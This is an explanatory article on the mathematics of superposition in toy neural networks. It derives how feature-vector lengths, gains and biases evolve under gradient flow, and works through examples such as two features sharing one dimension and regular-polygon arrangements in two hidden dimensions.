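# How the lengths of feature vectors develop in neural networks that represent features in superposition

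## The toy model, and what the length of a feature vector does

A neural network uses superposition when it stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a dog's ear. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, think that for most features, the network adds a vector specific to that feature to the hidden state when the feature is present. The vector's direction distinguishes the feature from others. Its length determines how far a feature of a given strength moves the hidden state, so a feature whose vector has almost no length barely changes it.

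A space of m dimensions can hold at most m vectors at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than that, some of their vectors must overlap, and reading along one of them also picks up part of the others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term superposition only when the vectors overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

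*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using colour. Suppose that red, green and blue each get a vector of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every colour then has a point in the plane, but some colours share one. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. No two colours share a point if at most two of the three primaries are ever present together. More generally, overlapping vectors cause less confusion when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero in most inputs, because few are then in use at once. A feature that represents a particular person, for example, is zero for most words in a text.

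### The network and its task

Much of what researchers know about vector lengths comes from a very small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained on synthetic data. Its input is a list x of n numbers, and each number x_i is one feature. With probability p_i, the firing probability, x_i takes a random value between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. Otherwise it is zero. The network squeezes the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original list:

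h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a list of n constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column i of W is the feature vector w_i, and its length is s_i. The hidden state h is the sum of all the feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover the value of feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with w_i, adds b_i and applies the ReLU.

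Training adjusts W and b so as to lower the average squared error,

L = average over inputs of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i says how much an error on feature i counts. Details of the set-up vary from study to study. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, for instance, give all features the same importance and let active values run from 0 to 2, so a bias from their networks is not directly comparable with one from the original.

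The model uses the same weights, called tied weights, to write a feature into the hidden state and to read it out. Elhage and colleagues chose tied weights because they make clear which direction in the hidden space corresponds to each feature, and because they work in practice.

### Gain, interference and bias

Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′_i = ReLU( s_i² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i )

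The factor s_i², called the gain, multiplies the feature's own value. The length is squared because the network uses the vector twice, once to write and once to read. Small differences in length therefore become larger differences in the output. A vector of length 0.5 returns a quarter of its feature's value, and one of length 1.2 returns 1.44 times that value.

The sum over the other features is the interference. Each inner product w_i · w_j equals s_i s_j times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If w_i alone is lengthened by a factor of c, its gain is multiplied by c² and its overlap with every other vector by c. In output i, the signal therefore grows relative to the interference, while in every other output, feature i causes c times as much interference. Lengthening a vector thus improves the output for its own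 feature but worsens the outputs for the features it overlaps with, at least where the overlaps are positive. The Gram matrix M = WᵀW contains the gains on its diagonal and the overlaps off it.

The network can't subtract the interference, because only the total reaches output i, and each feature's contribution can't be recovered from that total. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) therefore treats interference in large networks as noise, even though the input determines it exactly.

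The last part, the bias b_i, is the same for every input. If it is negative, the ReLU keeps the output at zero until signal and interference together exceed −b_i. This removes small amounts of interference from the outputs of absent features. The bias also lowers the outputs of present features by |b_i|, but a longer feature vector can make up for this loss by increasing the gain.

The loss shows the three parts at work most plainly when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues write it out for an input in which feature i has the value 1 and all others are zero:

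I_i (1 − ReLU(s_i² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)²

The first term is zero when the gain and bias add up to 1. The second term measures what feature i adds to the outputs of absent features. An overlap adds nothing to this term if it is negative or too small to pass the threshold. When no features are active, only positive biases add to the loss. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature, so these few terms account for most of the loss. When two or more features are active, the interferences add up and also distort the outputs of the features that are present.

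### What a length of 0, 1 or anything else means

If feature i has no interference, its output is ReLU(s_i² x_i + b_i), and perfect copying requires s_i² x_i + b_i = x_i for every value between 0 and 1. The slope s_i² must therefore be 1 and the intercept b_i must be 0, so the feature vector has length 1. Any other length is either a fault or a compromise with something else in the network. The following table gives the output of one isolated feature for four choices of length and bias. The bias in the first row assumes a firing probability of 0.05.

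| Length | Gain | Bias | Output for x_i = 1 | Output for x_i = 0.5 | Output for x_i = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.095 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

At length 0 the hidden state contains no information about the feature, so the model outputs the same constant for it on every input. The constant with the smallest squared error is the feature's average value, here 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and one reason for having a bias is that it lets the model output this value. The remaining error is the variance of x_i, which, as Guo and colleagues point out, does not depend on the number of hidden dimensions. The error from representing the feature does depend on how crowded the hidden space is.

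If a feature vector's length is between 0 and 1 and no bias compensates, the model outputs the feature at less than its true value. But a shorter vector also has smaller overlaps with the other feature vectors. Cowsik and colleagues describe a low gain and a strongly negative bias as two ways to reduce interference that has grown too large, and both distort the feature's value.

A length above 1 makes sense only if something, usually a negative bias, pulls the output down. For the output to be right at x_i = 1, the gain s_i² must equal 1 − b_i, as in the last row of the table. In that row, the output is exact at 1, too small for inputs between 0 and 1, and zero for inputs under 1/6. Elhage and colleagues give a different formula for the length, 1/(1 − b_i). With a negative b_i, this length is below 1, so the formula can only fit a convention in which the network subtracts the bias.

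Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot a larger example with hand-chosen weights. Fifty vectors of length 1 share 25 dimensions, any two have a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7, and six features are active with value 1. Before any bias is added, the outputs for those six are all above 6/7, and the other 44 are not. A bias of −6/7 therefore reduces the output for every inactive feature to zero, but it also leaves the six active ones far too small. Multiplying the outputs by 7/3 brings the active ones closer to 1. The network can do this without an extra step by lengthening every vector from 1 to about 1.53 and changing the bias to −2.

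If s_i² + b_i is below zero, an isolated feature never produces any output, even though its vector may be long. A zero output therefore doesn't prove that the feature is no longer represented in the hidden state.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one hidden dimension, so each feature vector is a single number. The useful choice is w_1 = +1 and w_2 = −1, with both biases at zero. Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is −1. The hidden state is x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1).

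If feature 1 has the value 0.6 and feature 2 is absent, the hidden state is 0.6. The first reading is 0.6 and the second is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both outputs are correct. If instead feature 2 has the value 0.6 and feature 1 is absent, the hidden state is −0.6 and both outputs are again correct. In these cases a single number represents both features without error, because its sign shows which one is present and its size shows how strongly. Without the ReLU, the output for the absent feature would be −0.6 instead of 0, an error as large as the signal.

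The scheme fails when both features are active. If both are at 0.6, they cancel, and the output is the same as if neither were active. A better decoder wouldn't help, because the hidden state contains only the difference between the two. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives an example in which an input with the first feature alone at 0.3 produces the same hidden state as an input with the two features at 0.6 and 0.3.

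How much this matters depends on how often both features fire at once. Shi and colleagues calculate it for features that are either 0 or 1 and fire independently with probability p. The pair makes an error only when both fire, which happens with probability p². Both features are then lost, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and reporting 0 for the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly favors the pair, because a bias can output the missing feature's average instead of 0. That lowers the error of leaving the feature out to p − p², and sharing is then better only when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the pair's error is 0.005, while storing only one feature gives an error of about 0.05 with or without the bias. This reduction in error requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that a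 purely linear decoder recovers at most half of each feature's variance from the same hidden state, however rare the features are.

### Separate weights for writing and reading

Many networks do not tie their weights. Samanta and colleagues, for example, use an encoder E and a separate decoder U, so that h = Ex and the output is ReLU(Uh + b). Feature i then has two vectors, e_i for writing it into h and u_i for reading it from h. Its gain is their inner product u_i · e_i, which Samanta and colleagues call the functional gain. Unlike s_i², it can be negative. The interference that feature j causes in output i is u_i · e_j, which can differ from u_j · e_i, the interference that feature i causes in output j.

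The length of either vector alone is then much less informative. An encoder vector of length 2 and a decoder vector of length 1/2 in the same direction give a gain of 1, as do two vectors of length 1. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies this freedom to multiply all the weights of one layer by some factor and divide those of the next by the same factor without changing the network's output. The output stays exactly the same only when all features are rescaled together. If a single feature doubles its encoder vector and halves its decoder vector, its gain stays the same, but it disturbs the other features' outputs twice as much and they disturb its output half as much.

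How the two layers share the length depends on their starting weights. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the rule for a network of two linear layers with two hidden dimensions. If training proceeds in very small steps, the weights into a hidden dimension and the weights out of it keep their initial difference in squared length. For example, with a single weight in each layer, the task fixes only the product of the two weights, and their starting values fix the difference between their squares. If the weights start equal and positive and the target product is 1, both end at 1. If their squares differ by 3 at the start, they reach the same product at about 1.82 and 0.55. A long encoder vector may therefore reflect the initialisation as much as the feature, so comparing networks with separate weights requires measuring the gain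 as well as the lengths.

Tied weights remove this freedom. Rotating all the feature vectors together still leaves the output unchanged, but it doesn't change their lengths either. Each s_i in the tied network therefore has a definite value that training must reach from random weights. The question is what makes a vector grow, at what length it stops growing, and why some vectors shrink to zero.

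## The equations for how a vector grows during training

Gradient descent trains the toy model by changing every weight a little at each step, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the steps are very small, the weights follow a smooth curve described by a set of differential equations called the gradient flow. These equations give the rate of change of the squared length of each feature vector, so they show what makes a vector longer or shorter.

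### From the loss to the lengths

Let the loss be half the expected squared error, with all features equally important:

L = ½ E[ Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)² ]

Here E is the average over inputs, and the factor ½ only removes a 2 from the derivatives. Output i is ReLU(z_i), where z_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j + b_i. The derivation needs one new quantity, the effective error:

δ_i = x_i − x′_i if z_i > 0, and δ_i = 0 otherwise

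When z_i is below zero, output i is zero and stays zero under a small change in the weights, so even a large error in that output contributes nothing to the gradient.

Raising the entry M_ij by a small amount ε raises z_i by εx_j, which lowers the loss by εE[δ_i x_j]. But the network has no separate control over each entry of M. Moving w_i changes M_ij and M_ji together, because both equal w_i · w_j, and it changes M_ii twice as fast as it would change a single overlap. Adding up these effects gives the motion of one feature vector:

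dw_i/dt = 2E[δ_i x_i] w_i + Σ_{j≠i} E[δ_i x_j + δ_j x_i] w_j

The first term stretches or shrinks w_i along its own direction, and the others push it towards or away from the other feature vectors. With the matrix Φ = −E[δxᵀ + xδᵀ], the whole flow takes three lines:

dW/dt = −WΦ

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

db_i/dt = E[δ_i]

The second line follows from the first by the product rule, since M = WᵀW and Φ is symmetric. If the features differ in importance, each δ_i is multiplied by that feature's importance, I_i.

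*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same flow in an appendix, but its constants are inconsistent. The theorem defines Φ as half the sum above, the proof uses the full sum, and the main text omits the ½ from the loss. The paper also gives two formulas, with opposite signs, for how the eigenvectors of M turn. Only the one derived from the flow has the sign that the flow implies.

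Φ depends on W only through M, so the current lengths, overlaps and biases determine how they change, regardless of how the vectors as a group are oriented in the hidden space. Every change the flow makes to a feature vector is a combination of the current feature vectors, so if they all start at zero, they stay at zero. This is one reason training has to start from random weights.

The diagonal of the second line gives the rate of change of the gain:

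d(s_i²)/dt = −2s_i² Φ_ii − 2 Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) Φ_ij

Writing out Φ turns this into

d(s_i²)/dt = 4s_i² E[δ_i x_i] + 2 Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) E[δ_i x_j + δ_j x_i]

Elhage and colleagues call the two competing forces in their loss "feature benefit" and "interference", and Ivanov and colleagues apply these names to the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of Φ. If output i is too low on average when feature i is present, the benefit term is positive and lengthens w_i. The interference term depends on the overlaps of w_i with the vectors of other features. For example, if w_i and w_j overlap positively and feature j firing alone pushes output i above zero, δ_i is negative. The product of overlap and error is then negative, and w_i gets shorter.

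The equation becomes simpler if no two features ever fire together, all biases are zero, and each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 when it fires. The average of x_i² is then p/3, and

d(s_i²)/dt = (4p/3) [ s_i²(1 − s_i²) − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² ]

Only positive overlaps shorten a vector here. For instance, two equally long vectors held 60 degrees apart would stop growing at a gain of 0.8. If they were free to rotate, they would also turn away from each other, and once the angle reached 90 degrees both gains could rise to 1.

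### One feature: slow start, fast middle, slow end

Consider a network with a single feature and a bias held at zero. Write u for the gain s². The output is ux, the effective error is (1 − u)x, and the flow reduces to

du/dt = (4p/3) u(1 − u)

This is the logistic equation, best known as a model of a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Its solution from a starting gain u_0 is

u(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − u_0)/u_0) e^(−4pt/3))

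The factor 1 − u stops the growth when the gain u reaches 1, where the output is correct. The factor u makes growth slow at first, because the same vector both writes the feature into the hidden state and reads it back out. While the vector is short, it writes the feature weakly, so stronger reading improves the output only slightly, and stronger writing likewise helps little because the reading is weak. Growth is fastest at u = ½ and then slows as the error shrinks.

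The time to go from u_0 to ½ is (3/(4p)) ln((1 − u_0)/u_0). From a gain of 0.01 (a length of 0.1), this takes about 34 time units if p = 0.1 and about 345 if p = 0.01. A feature that fires a tenth as often therefore takes ten times as long, although both end at the same length. The starting length matters much less, since reducing it tenfold to 0.01 only doubles the time at p = 0.1, to about 69 time units.

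Training the bias as well changes little. While the gain is still low, the bias moves quickly to about (1 − u)p/2, the average amount by which the output would otherwise fall short. This removes part of the error that drives the growth, so the factor p/3 in the equation becomes the variance of the feature, p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the gain then takes about 37 time units to reach ½, instead of 34. As the gain approaches 1, the bias returns to zero.

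Curves of this shape were familiar long before the toy model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that have several layers but no ReLU or other nonlinearity. They considered inputs whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and split the task into independent modes, each linking one pattern in the input to one in the output with a strength s. (This s is a property of the data and has nothing to do with a vector's length.) With two layers of weights that start equal and small, the product u of a mode's two weights follows

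τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The origin is a critical point, meaning that the gradient there is zero, but an unstable one, so the smallest weight grows away from it. In their simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights came close to this curve, and so did a network with a tanh nonlinearity on the same task, though they expected the second result to depend on the task.

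In their equation, the strength s sets both how fast a mode grows and how large it gets. In the toy model, a feature's frequency sets how fast its vector grows, but the target gain is 1 for every isolated feature, whatever its frequency. A rare feature with a short vector may therefore still be growing, so its length early in training doesn't indicate whether the network will eventually represent it.

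The slow start occurs because two weights are multiplied together. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained only a matrix between a fixed encoder and a fixed decoder. Without superposition, each coefficient in that matrix approaches its target as 1 − e^(−kt), with a rate k proportional to the feature's frequency. The coefficient grows fastest at the beginning because no second weight has to grow with it.

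The tenfold rule may not apply to a crowded network. When the researchers in the same study compressed 1,024 features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions and added a trained bias and a ReLU, features of very different frequency improved in parallel. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t whatever the spread of frequencies. Their encoder vectors had a fixed length of 1, and all features shared the trained matrix, so learning a common feature also changed the gains of rare ones. In the tied toy model, each feature has its own vector and affects the others through the interference term. It is uncertain how closely the two cases match, but the growth time is exactly proportional to 1/p only when nothing else disturbs the feature.

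### Two opposed features, with and without a ReLU

A second example shows how interference changes the length at which a vector stops growing. The two opposed features again share one hidden dimension, but their length can now vary, with w_1 = s and w_2 = −s, so both have gain g = s². The hidden state is s(x_1 − x_2).

First leave out the ReLU, and let the two inputs be independent, with mean zero and variance v. Output 1 is g(x_1 − x_2), so its error is (1 − g)x_1 + gx_2, and the flow is

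dg/dt = 4gv(1 − g) − 4g²v = 4gv(1 − 2g)

The first part is the benefit and the second is the interference. They balance at g = ½, where the vector's length is about 0.71. Each output is then half of its own feature minus half of the other. It recovers half the variance, which is the limit Shi and colleagues found for any linear decoder in this situation. With a free bias, the result also holds for inputs with a non-zero mean, because the bias can subtract the mean.

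The next example restores the ReLU, holds both biases at zero, and uses the same inputs as the first example. When feature 1 is absent, output 1 is zero, which is correct at any gain, so δ_1 is zero. If only feature 1 fires, the output is gx_1, and the best gain is 1. If both fire, the output is g(x_1 − x_2) when x_1 is larger and zero otherwise.

For this pair, the flow is dg/dt = 4gE[δ_1(x_1 − x_2)]. The case with feature 1 alone contributes (1 − g)p(1 − p)/3 to the expectation. When both features fire and x_1 is the larger, the average of x_1(x_1 − x_2) contributes p²/8, and the average of (x_1 − x_2)² contributes −gp²/12. Setting the total to zero gives

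g = (8 − 5p) / (8 − 6p)

The best gain is 1.1 at p = 0.5 and about 1.01 at p = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as p approaches zero. So interference raises the gain slightly above 1 when there is a ReLU, but halves it when there isn't.

The reversal follows from the two terms of the flow. At a gain of 1 and p = 0.1, the interference term is about −0.0033, so it still acts to shorten the vectors. In the linear case, it would be −0.133 at the same gain, for inputs that fire equally often but take values between −1 and 1. Most of the linear term comes from inputs on which the other feature fires alone. The ReLU removes their contribution, leaving only that of the rare inputs on which both features fire.

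On these inputs, the larger feature's output is too low by the value of the smaller feature. A longer vector partly corrects this, so the benefit term is about +0.005, even though a gain of 1 would leave no error for an isolated feature. The sum is positive, so the vectors grow a little further. "Benefit" is therefore an imperfect name for the diagonal term, which here includes errors caused by interference.

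If the biases are also trained, they settle near 0.001 at p = 0.1, and the gain settles near 1.012. Fixing the biases at zero therefore changes the example very little.

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved the expected loss exactly for two features in one dimension, also without biases but allowing the features to differ in importance. McGrath found that the best weights often differ from the values 0, 1 and −1 that the paper compared, and that they change smoothly with sparsity. For important features that are not very sparse, McGrath also found a solution in which the two vectors point the same way and are each about 1/√2 long.

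In this second solution, both vectors are positive and all inputs are at least zero, so an active feature always turns on both outputs. The ReLU therefore never removes interference, and the best gain is ½, as in the linear network, which is consistent with the explanation above. If the features are equally important, this arrangement has a lower loss than the opposed pair only when p is above about 0.58.

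Gradient flow can still end there when features are much sparser. If two short vectors start with the same sign and the biases stay at zero, the network behaves as a linear one throughout. Both vectors then keep that sign and approach a length of 1/√2 for any p above zero, even where opposed vectors of length about 1 would give a far smaller error. The starting signs therefore decide the final lengths. With more hidden dimensions, the vectors can turn away from each other without passing through zero, so this problem is specific to one dimension with fixed biases.

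### When a vector of length zero stays at zero

The right-hand side of the gain equation is always zero when s_i = 0, because the overlaps vanish along with the gain. This doesn't prove that the vector stays put. A vector that leaves zero at constant speed has a gain proportional to t², whose rate of change is also zero at the first instant. The equation for the vector itself settles the matter. At w_i = 0 it reads

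dw_i/dt = Σ_{j≠i} E[δ_i x_j + δ_j x_i] w_j

Zero length is a critical point if this sum is zero and the biases have also stopped changing. If the features fire independently, δ_j is independent of x_i, because feature i doesn't reach the hidden state. E[δ_j x_i] then equals E[δ_j] times the mean of x_i. Once a trained bias j has stopped changing, E[δ_j] is zero, so E[δ_j x_i] is zero too. If E[δ_j] isn't zero, for example because all biases are fixed at zero, the other outputs may be too low on average. The flow can then pull w_i away from zero so that feature i serves as a crude substitute for the missing bias.

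The remaining part, E[δ_i x_j], depends on feature i's bias. If b_i is zero or negative, output i is off and δ_i is zero. If b_i is positive, it settles at the mean of x_i. The error x_i − b_i then averages zero and is uncorrelated with x_j because the features are independent, so E[δ_i x_j] is zero. In both cases, a vector of length zero stays at zero once all the biases have settled.

When the bias is positive and equals the feature's mean, a tiny vector at right angles to every other vector grows as dw_i/dt = 2Var(x_i)w_i, so zero length is unstable. If the hidden space is full, growth also has to overcome interference. When the bias is negative, a tiny vector can't lift the output above zero, so the benefit term is zero. The feature can still disturb other outputs, which usually shortens the vector again.

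*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proves that both kinds of critical point exist in networks with two hidden dimensions. Each input has exactly one active feature, and all c features are equally likely. The represented features form a regular polygon, and the other features have vectors of length zero, with a bias that is either any negative number or 1/(2c), the feature's mean. The features don't fire independently, but the pulls from the represented features still cancel because the vectors of a regular polygon add up to zero.

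### Outputs cut off from their own gradient

Even a long vector loses its benefit term if b_i is below −s_i². Output i then stays off whenever feature i fires alone, so δ_i is zero and these inputs change neither the length nor the bias. The network loses the whole value of the feature on these inputs, but this error produces no gradient.

Chen, Lau and colleagues' exact loss formula for one active feature at a time contains the same condition. For biases of zero or below, feature i's own error depends on its length and bias only if b_i lies between −s_i² and 0, and is constant below that range. They also prove that there are critical points, which they call exotic, with four vectors at right angles or opposite to one another, like the points of a compass. Each vector normally has length 1 and bias 0, but any of the four can instead have a negative bias and any length whose square is less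 than −b_i. Such a vector has no positive overlap with the others, so it does not affect their outputs, and the loss is the same for every permitted length.

Whether a feature begins to grow can therefore depend on the starting values. With a bias of −0.02, a vector of length 0.1 has a gain of 0.01, and its output stays off whenever the feature fires alone. At length 0.2, the gain is 0.04, and the output turns on for feature values above one half. On those inputs the output is far too low, so δ_i is positive, and both the length and the bias rise.

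An isolated feature whose output still turns on doesn't drift into the cut-off region under the flow. As long as its gain is at most 1 and its bias is negative, the error is positive whenever the output is on, which moves the bias up, away from −s_i². But if another feature j fires alone and turns on output i, the error δ_i is negative and b_i falls toward −s_i².

Other features can also restore some of the missing gradient. For example, a feature with gain 0.3 and bias −0.4, which is cut off, might overlap by 0.5 with a second feature, where both have the value 1 whenever they fire. When both fire, z_i is 0.4, the output turns on, and the error of 0.6 acts to lengthen the vector and raise the bias. When the second feature fires alone, z_i is 0.1, and the error of −0.1 lowers the bias. At p = 0.05, the second feature fires alone 19 times as often as both fire together. The average push on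 the bias is 0.0025 × 0.6 − 0.0475 × 0.1, or about −0.003, so the bias moves further below zero. Sparsity therefore makes it less likely that another feature will rescue the one that is cut off.

### What the equations leave out

Real training takes discrete steps, and with plain gradient descent on the loss above, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001, the isolated feature with p = 0.1 takes about 34,000 steps to reach a gain of ½, and the one with p = 0.01 takes about 345,000. Leaving the factor of ½ out of the loss, or averaging the error over features instead of summing it, changes these numbers by a constant factor. Large steps can also take the parameters to values that gradient flow would not reach. For example, a single step may carry a bias from just above −s_i² to just below it, and the feature's own gradient then vanishes.

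The flow also averages over all inputs, while training uses small random batches. If a feature fires once in a thousand inputs and each batch contains a hundred inputs, about nine batches in ten don't contain the feature. Its vector therefore grows in bursts, and between them only interference from other features can move it. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, derived equations for training with such random samples, and these equations become exact as the number of input dimensions grows. They found that nonlinear autoencoders learn the main directions of variation in their inputs one after another, and that training the bias is important when the nonlinearity is a ReLU.

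The choice of optimiser probably has the largest effect on growth times. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that under gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The gap is smaller under Adam and under methods that use only the sign of the gradient. They reproduced the effect in language transformers, image networks and linear models, and proved that in continuous time gradient descent is slow on rare classes while sign descent isn't.

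Their rare items are output classes, whereas the toy model's are input features, but the one-feature example shows why a similar effect is likely in the toy model. Under sign descent, the feature vector's length grows at a constant speed whatever the value of p, without the S-shaped start. Adam behaves somewhere between gradient descent and sign descent. Its step is roughly the average gradient divided by the gradient's typical size, and for an isolated feature the average gradient is proportional to p. If nearly every batch contains the feature, the typical size is also proportional to p, so the step doesn't depend on p. If most batches lack the feature, the typical size is proportional to √p, so the step is also proportional to √p, and the vector for a feature that is ten times rarer takes about three times as long to grow.

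The loss used here also has no penalty on the weights. Weight decay would shorten every vector at a rate proportional to its length, including vectors whose outputs are off and which would otherwise stay fixed. None of these changes to the optimiser moves the critical points of the loss itself, but they can change which one a vector reaches and how long it takes.

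## Exact lengths and biases in two hidden dimensions

McGrath's exact calculation covered two features and left out the biases. Chen, Lau and colleagues included the biases and allowed any number of features, c. They kept the problem solvable by assuming that features are so sparse that every input has exactly one active feature. Each of the c features is equally likely to be the active one, and its value is then uniform between 0 and 1. Their loss formula holds for any number of hidden dimensions, but their solutions are for two, where each feature vector is an arrow in a plane.

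### The loss formula

Suppose feature j is active with value x. Its own output is ReLU(g_j x + b_j), where g_j = s_j² is the gain. Any other output i is ReLU(M_ij x + b_i). Each output is a straight line in x, cut off at zero, so averaging its squared error over x takes only elementary integration. Without the factor ½ used in the last section, the loss is

L = H / (3c)

where H adds up one piece for every pair of an output i and an active feature. The piece depends on whether, and where, the output switches on:

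| Bias b_i | Active feature | Condition | Piece of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | i | g_i > 0 and g_i ≥ −b_i | (1 − g_i)² − 3(1 − g_i)b_i + 3b_i² + b_i³/g_i + b_i³/g_i² |
| Zero or negative | i | otherwise | 1 |
| Zero or negative | another, j | M_ij > −b_i | (M_ij + b_i)³ / M_ij |
| Zero or negative | another, j | otherwise | 0 |
| Positive | i | none | (1 − g_i)² − 3(1 − g_i)b_i + 3b_i² |
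| Positive | another, j | M_ij ≥ −b_i | M_ij² + 3M_ij b_i + 3b_i² |
| Positive | another, j | M_ij < −b_i | −b_i³ / M_ij |

The paper misprints the last condition in its lemma, but the appendix proof uses the one shown here. An output that never responds to its own feature adds 1 to H, so H measures the error in units of one lost feature.

The third row is the interference, which shrinks quickly as the bias becomes negative. Two unit vectors 72 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.309. With a bias of zero, one such neighbour adds 0.095 to H through output i. A bias of −0.1 lowers the peak of the unwanted output by about a third, but lowers its contribution to H by 69%, to 0.030. At a gain of 1, the same bias raises the feature's own error from zero to only 0.028, so a small negative bias removes much more error than it causes.

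### Why regular polygons are critical points

Four vectors of length 1, arranged like the points of a compass, have no positive overlaps, so with biases of 0 all four outputs are perfect. A fifth vector has to lie less than 90 degrees from at least one of the others, so some interference is unavoidable.

When k vectors of equal length are spaced at equal angles and have equal biases, the neighbours on either side of each vector push it equally hard in opposite directions, so it doesn't turn. The slope of the loss with respect to length is the same for every vector, and so is the slope with respect to bias. This leaves only one length and one bias to find, at which both slopes are zero. Chen, Lau and colleagues wrote these conditions as two polynomial equations and solved them with computer algebra.

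A shorter route gives the same numbers for polygons with five to eight sides, in which only the two nearest neighbours can switch an output on. Write κ for the cosine of the angle between neighbours, and r = −b/g for the feature value at which a feature's own output starts. Each output then contributes

h = 1 − g(1 − r)²(2 + r) + g²[(1 − r)³ + 2(κ − r)³/κ]

For any given r, this is a quadratic in g with a single lowest point, so it is enough to try values of r until h is smallest. The solutions are:

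| Sides | Length | Bias | Gain | Own output starts at x = | Own output at x = 1 | Neighbour's output starts at x = | Neighbour's output at x = 1 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.17046 | −0.28230 | 1.370 | 0.206 | 1.088 | 0.667 | 0.141 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 1.32053 | −0.61814 | 1.744 | 0.354 | 1.126 | 0.709 | 0.254 | 0.867 |
| 7 | 1.44839 | −0.96691 | 2.098 | 0.461 | 1.131 | 0.739 | 0.341 | 1.749 |
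| 8 | 1.5504 | −1.2912 | 2.404 | 0.537 | 1.113 | 0.760 | 0.409 | 2.773 |

When there are exactly as many features as sides, the polygons with five to eight sides are local minima. Any small change other than rotating the whole figure raises the loss.

### The pentagon worked through

In the pentagon, each vector is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and overlaps with each by 1.370 × 0.309 = 0.423. It is 144 degrees from the other two vectors, and its overlap with them is negative. If one feature is active with value x, its own output is ReLU(1.370x − 0.282), each neighbour's output is ReLU(0.423x − 0.282), and the other two outputs are zero.

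At x = 0.1 all five outputs are zero, so the feature is lost. The feature's own output becomes positive above x = 0.206. It is too low at x = 0.5, where it is 0.403, and equals x at x = 0.763. Beyond that it is too high, reaching 1.088 at x = 1. The neighbours' outputs should always be zero, but they become positive above x = 0.667 and reach 0.141 at x = 1.

The bias stops changing when an output's errors average zero over the inputs that turn the output on. The output is too low by 0.047 on average when its own feature is active, and each of its two neighbours pushes it up by 0.0235 when active, so the errors cancel. The length stops changing when the two terms of the growth equation in the last section cancel. After dividing by the firing probability, the benefit term is +0.071 and the interference term is −0.071. The benefit term is positive because the output is too low over most of the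 range of x, although it is too high at x = 1.

Each feature adds 0.034 to H because its own value is distorted, and 0.013 because it produces false outputs for its neighbours. The filtering therefore causes nearly three quarters of the remaining error, and the rest is interference that it doesn't remove.

### How length makes up for the bias

The loss formula also gives the error for pentagons that are not allowed to adjust both quantities:

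| Pentagon | Length | Bias | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adjusted | 1 | 0 | 0.955 |
| Only the length adjusted | 0.916 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Only the bias adjusted | 1 | −0.125 | 0.416 |
| Both adjusted | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 |

The first pentagon is hardly better than a square that omits the fifth feature and has H = 1. The best response to crowding is to shorten the vectors if the bias has to stay at zero, but to lengthen them if the bias can become negative and act as a threshold.

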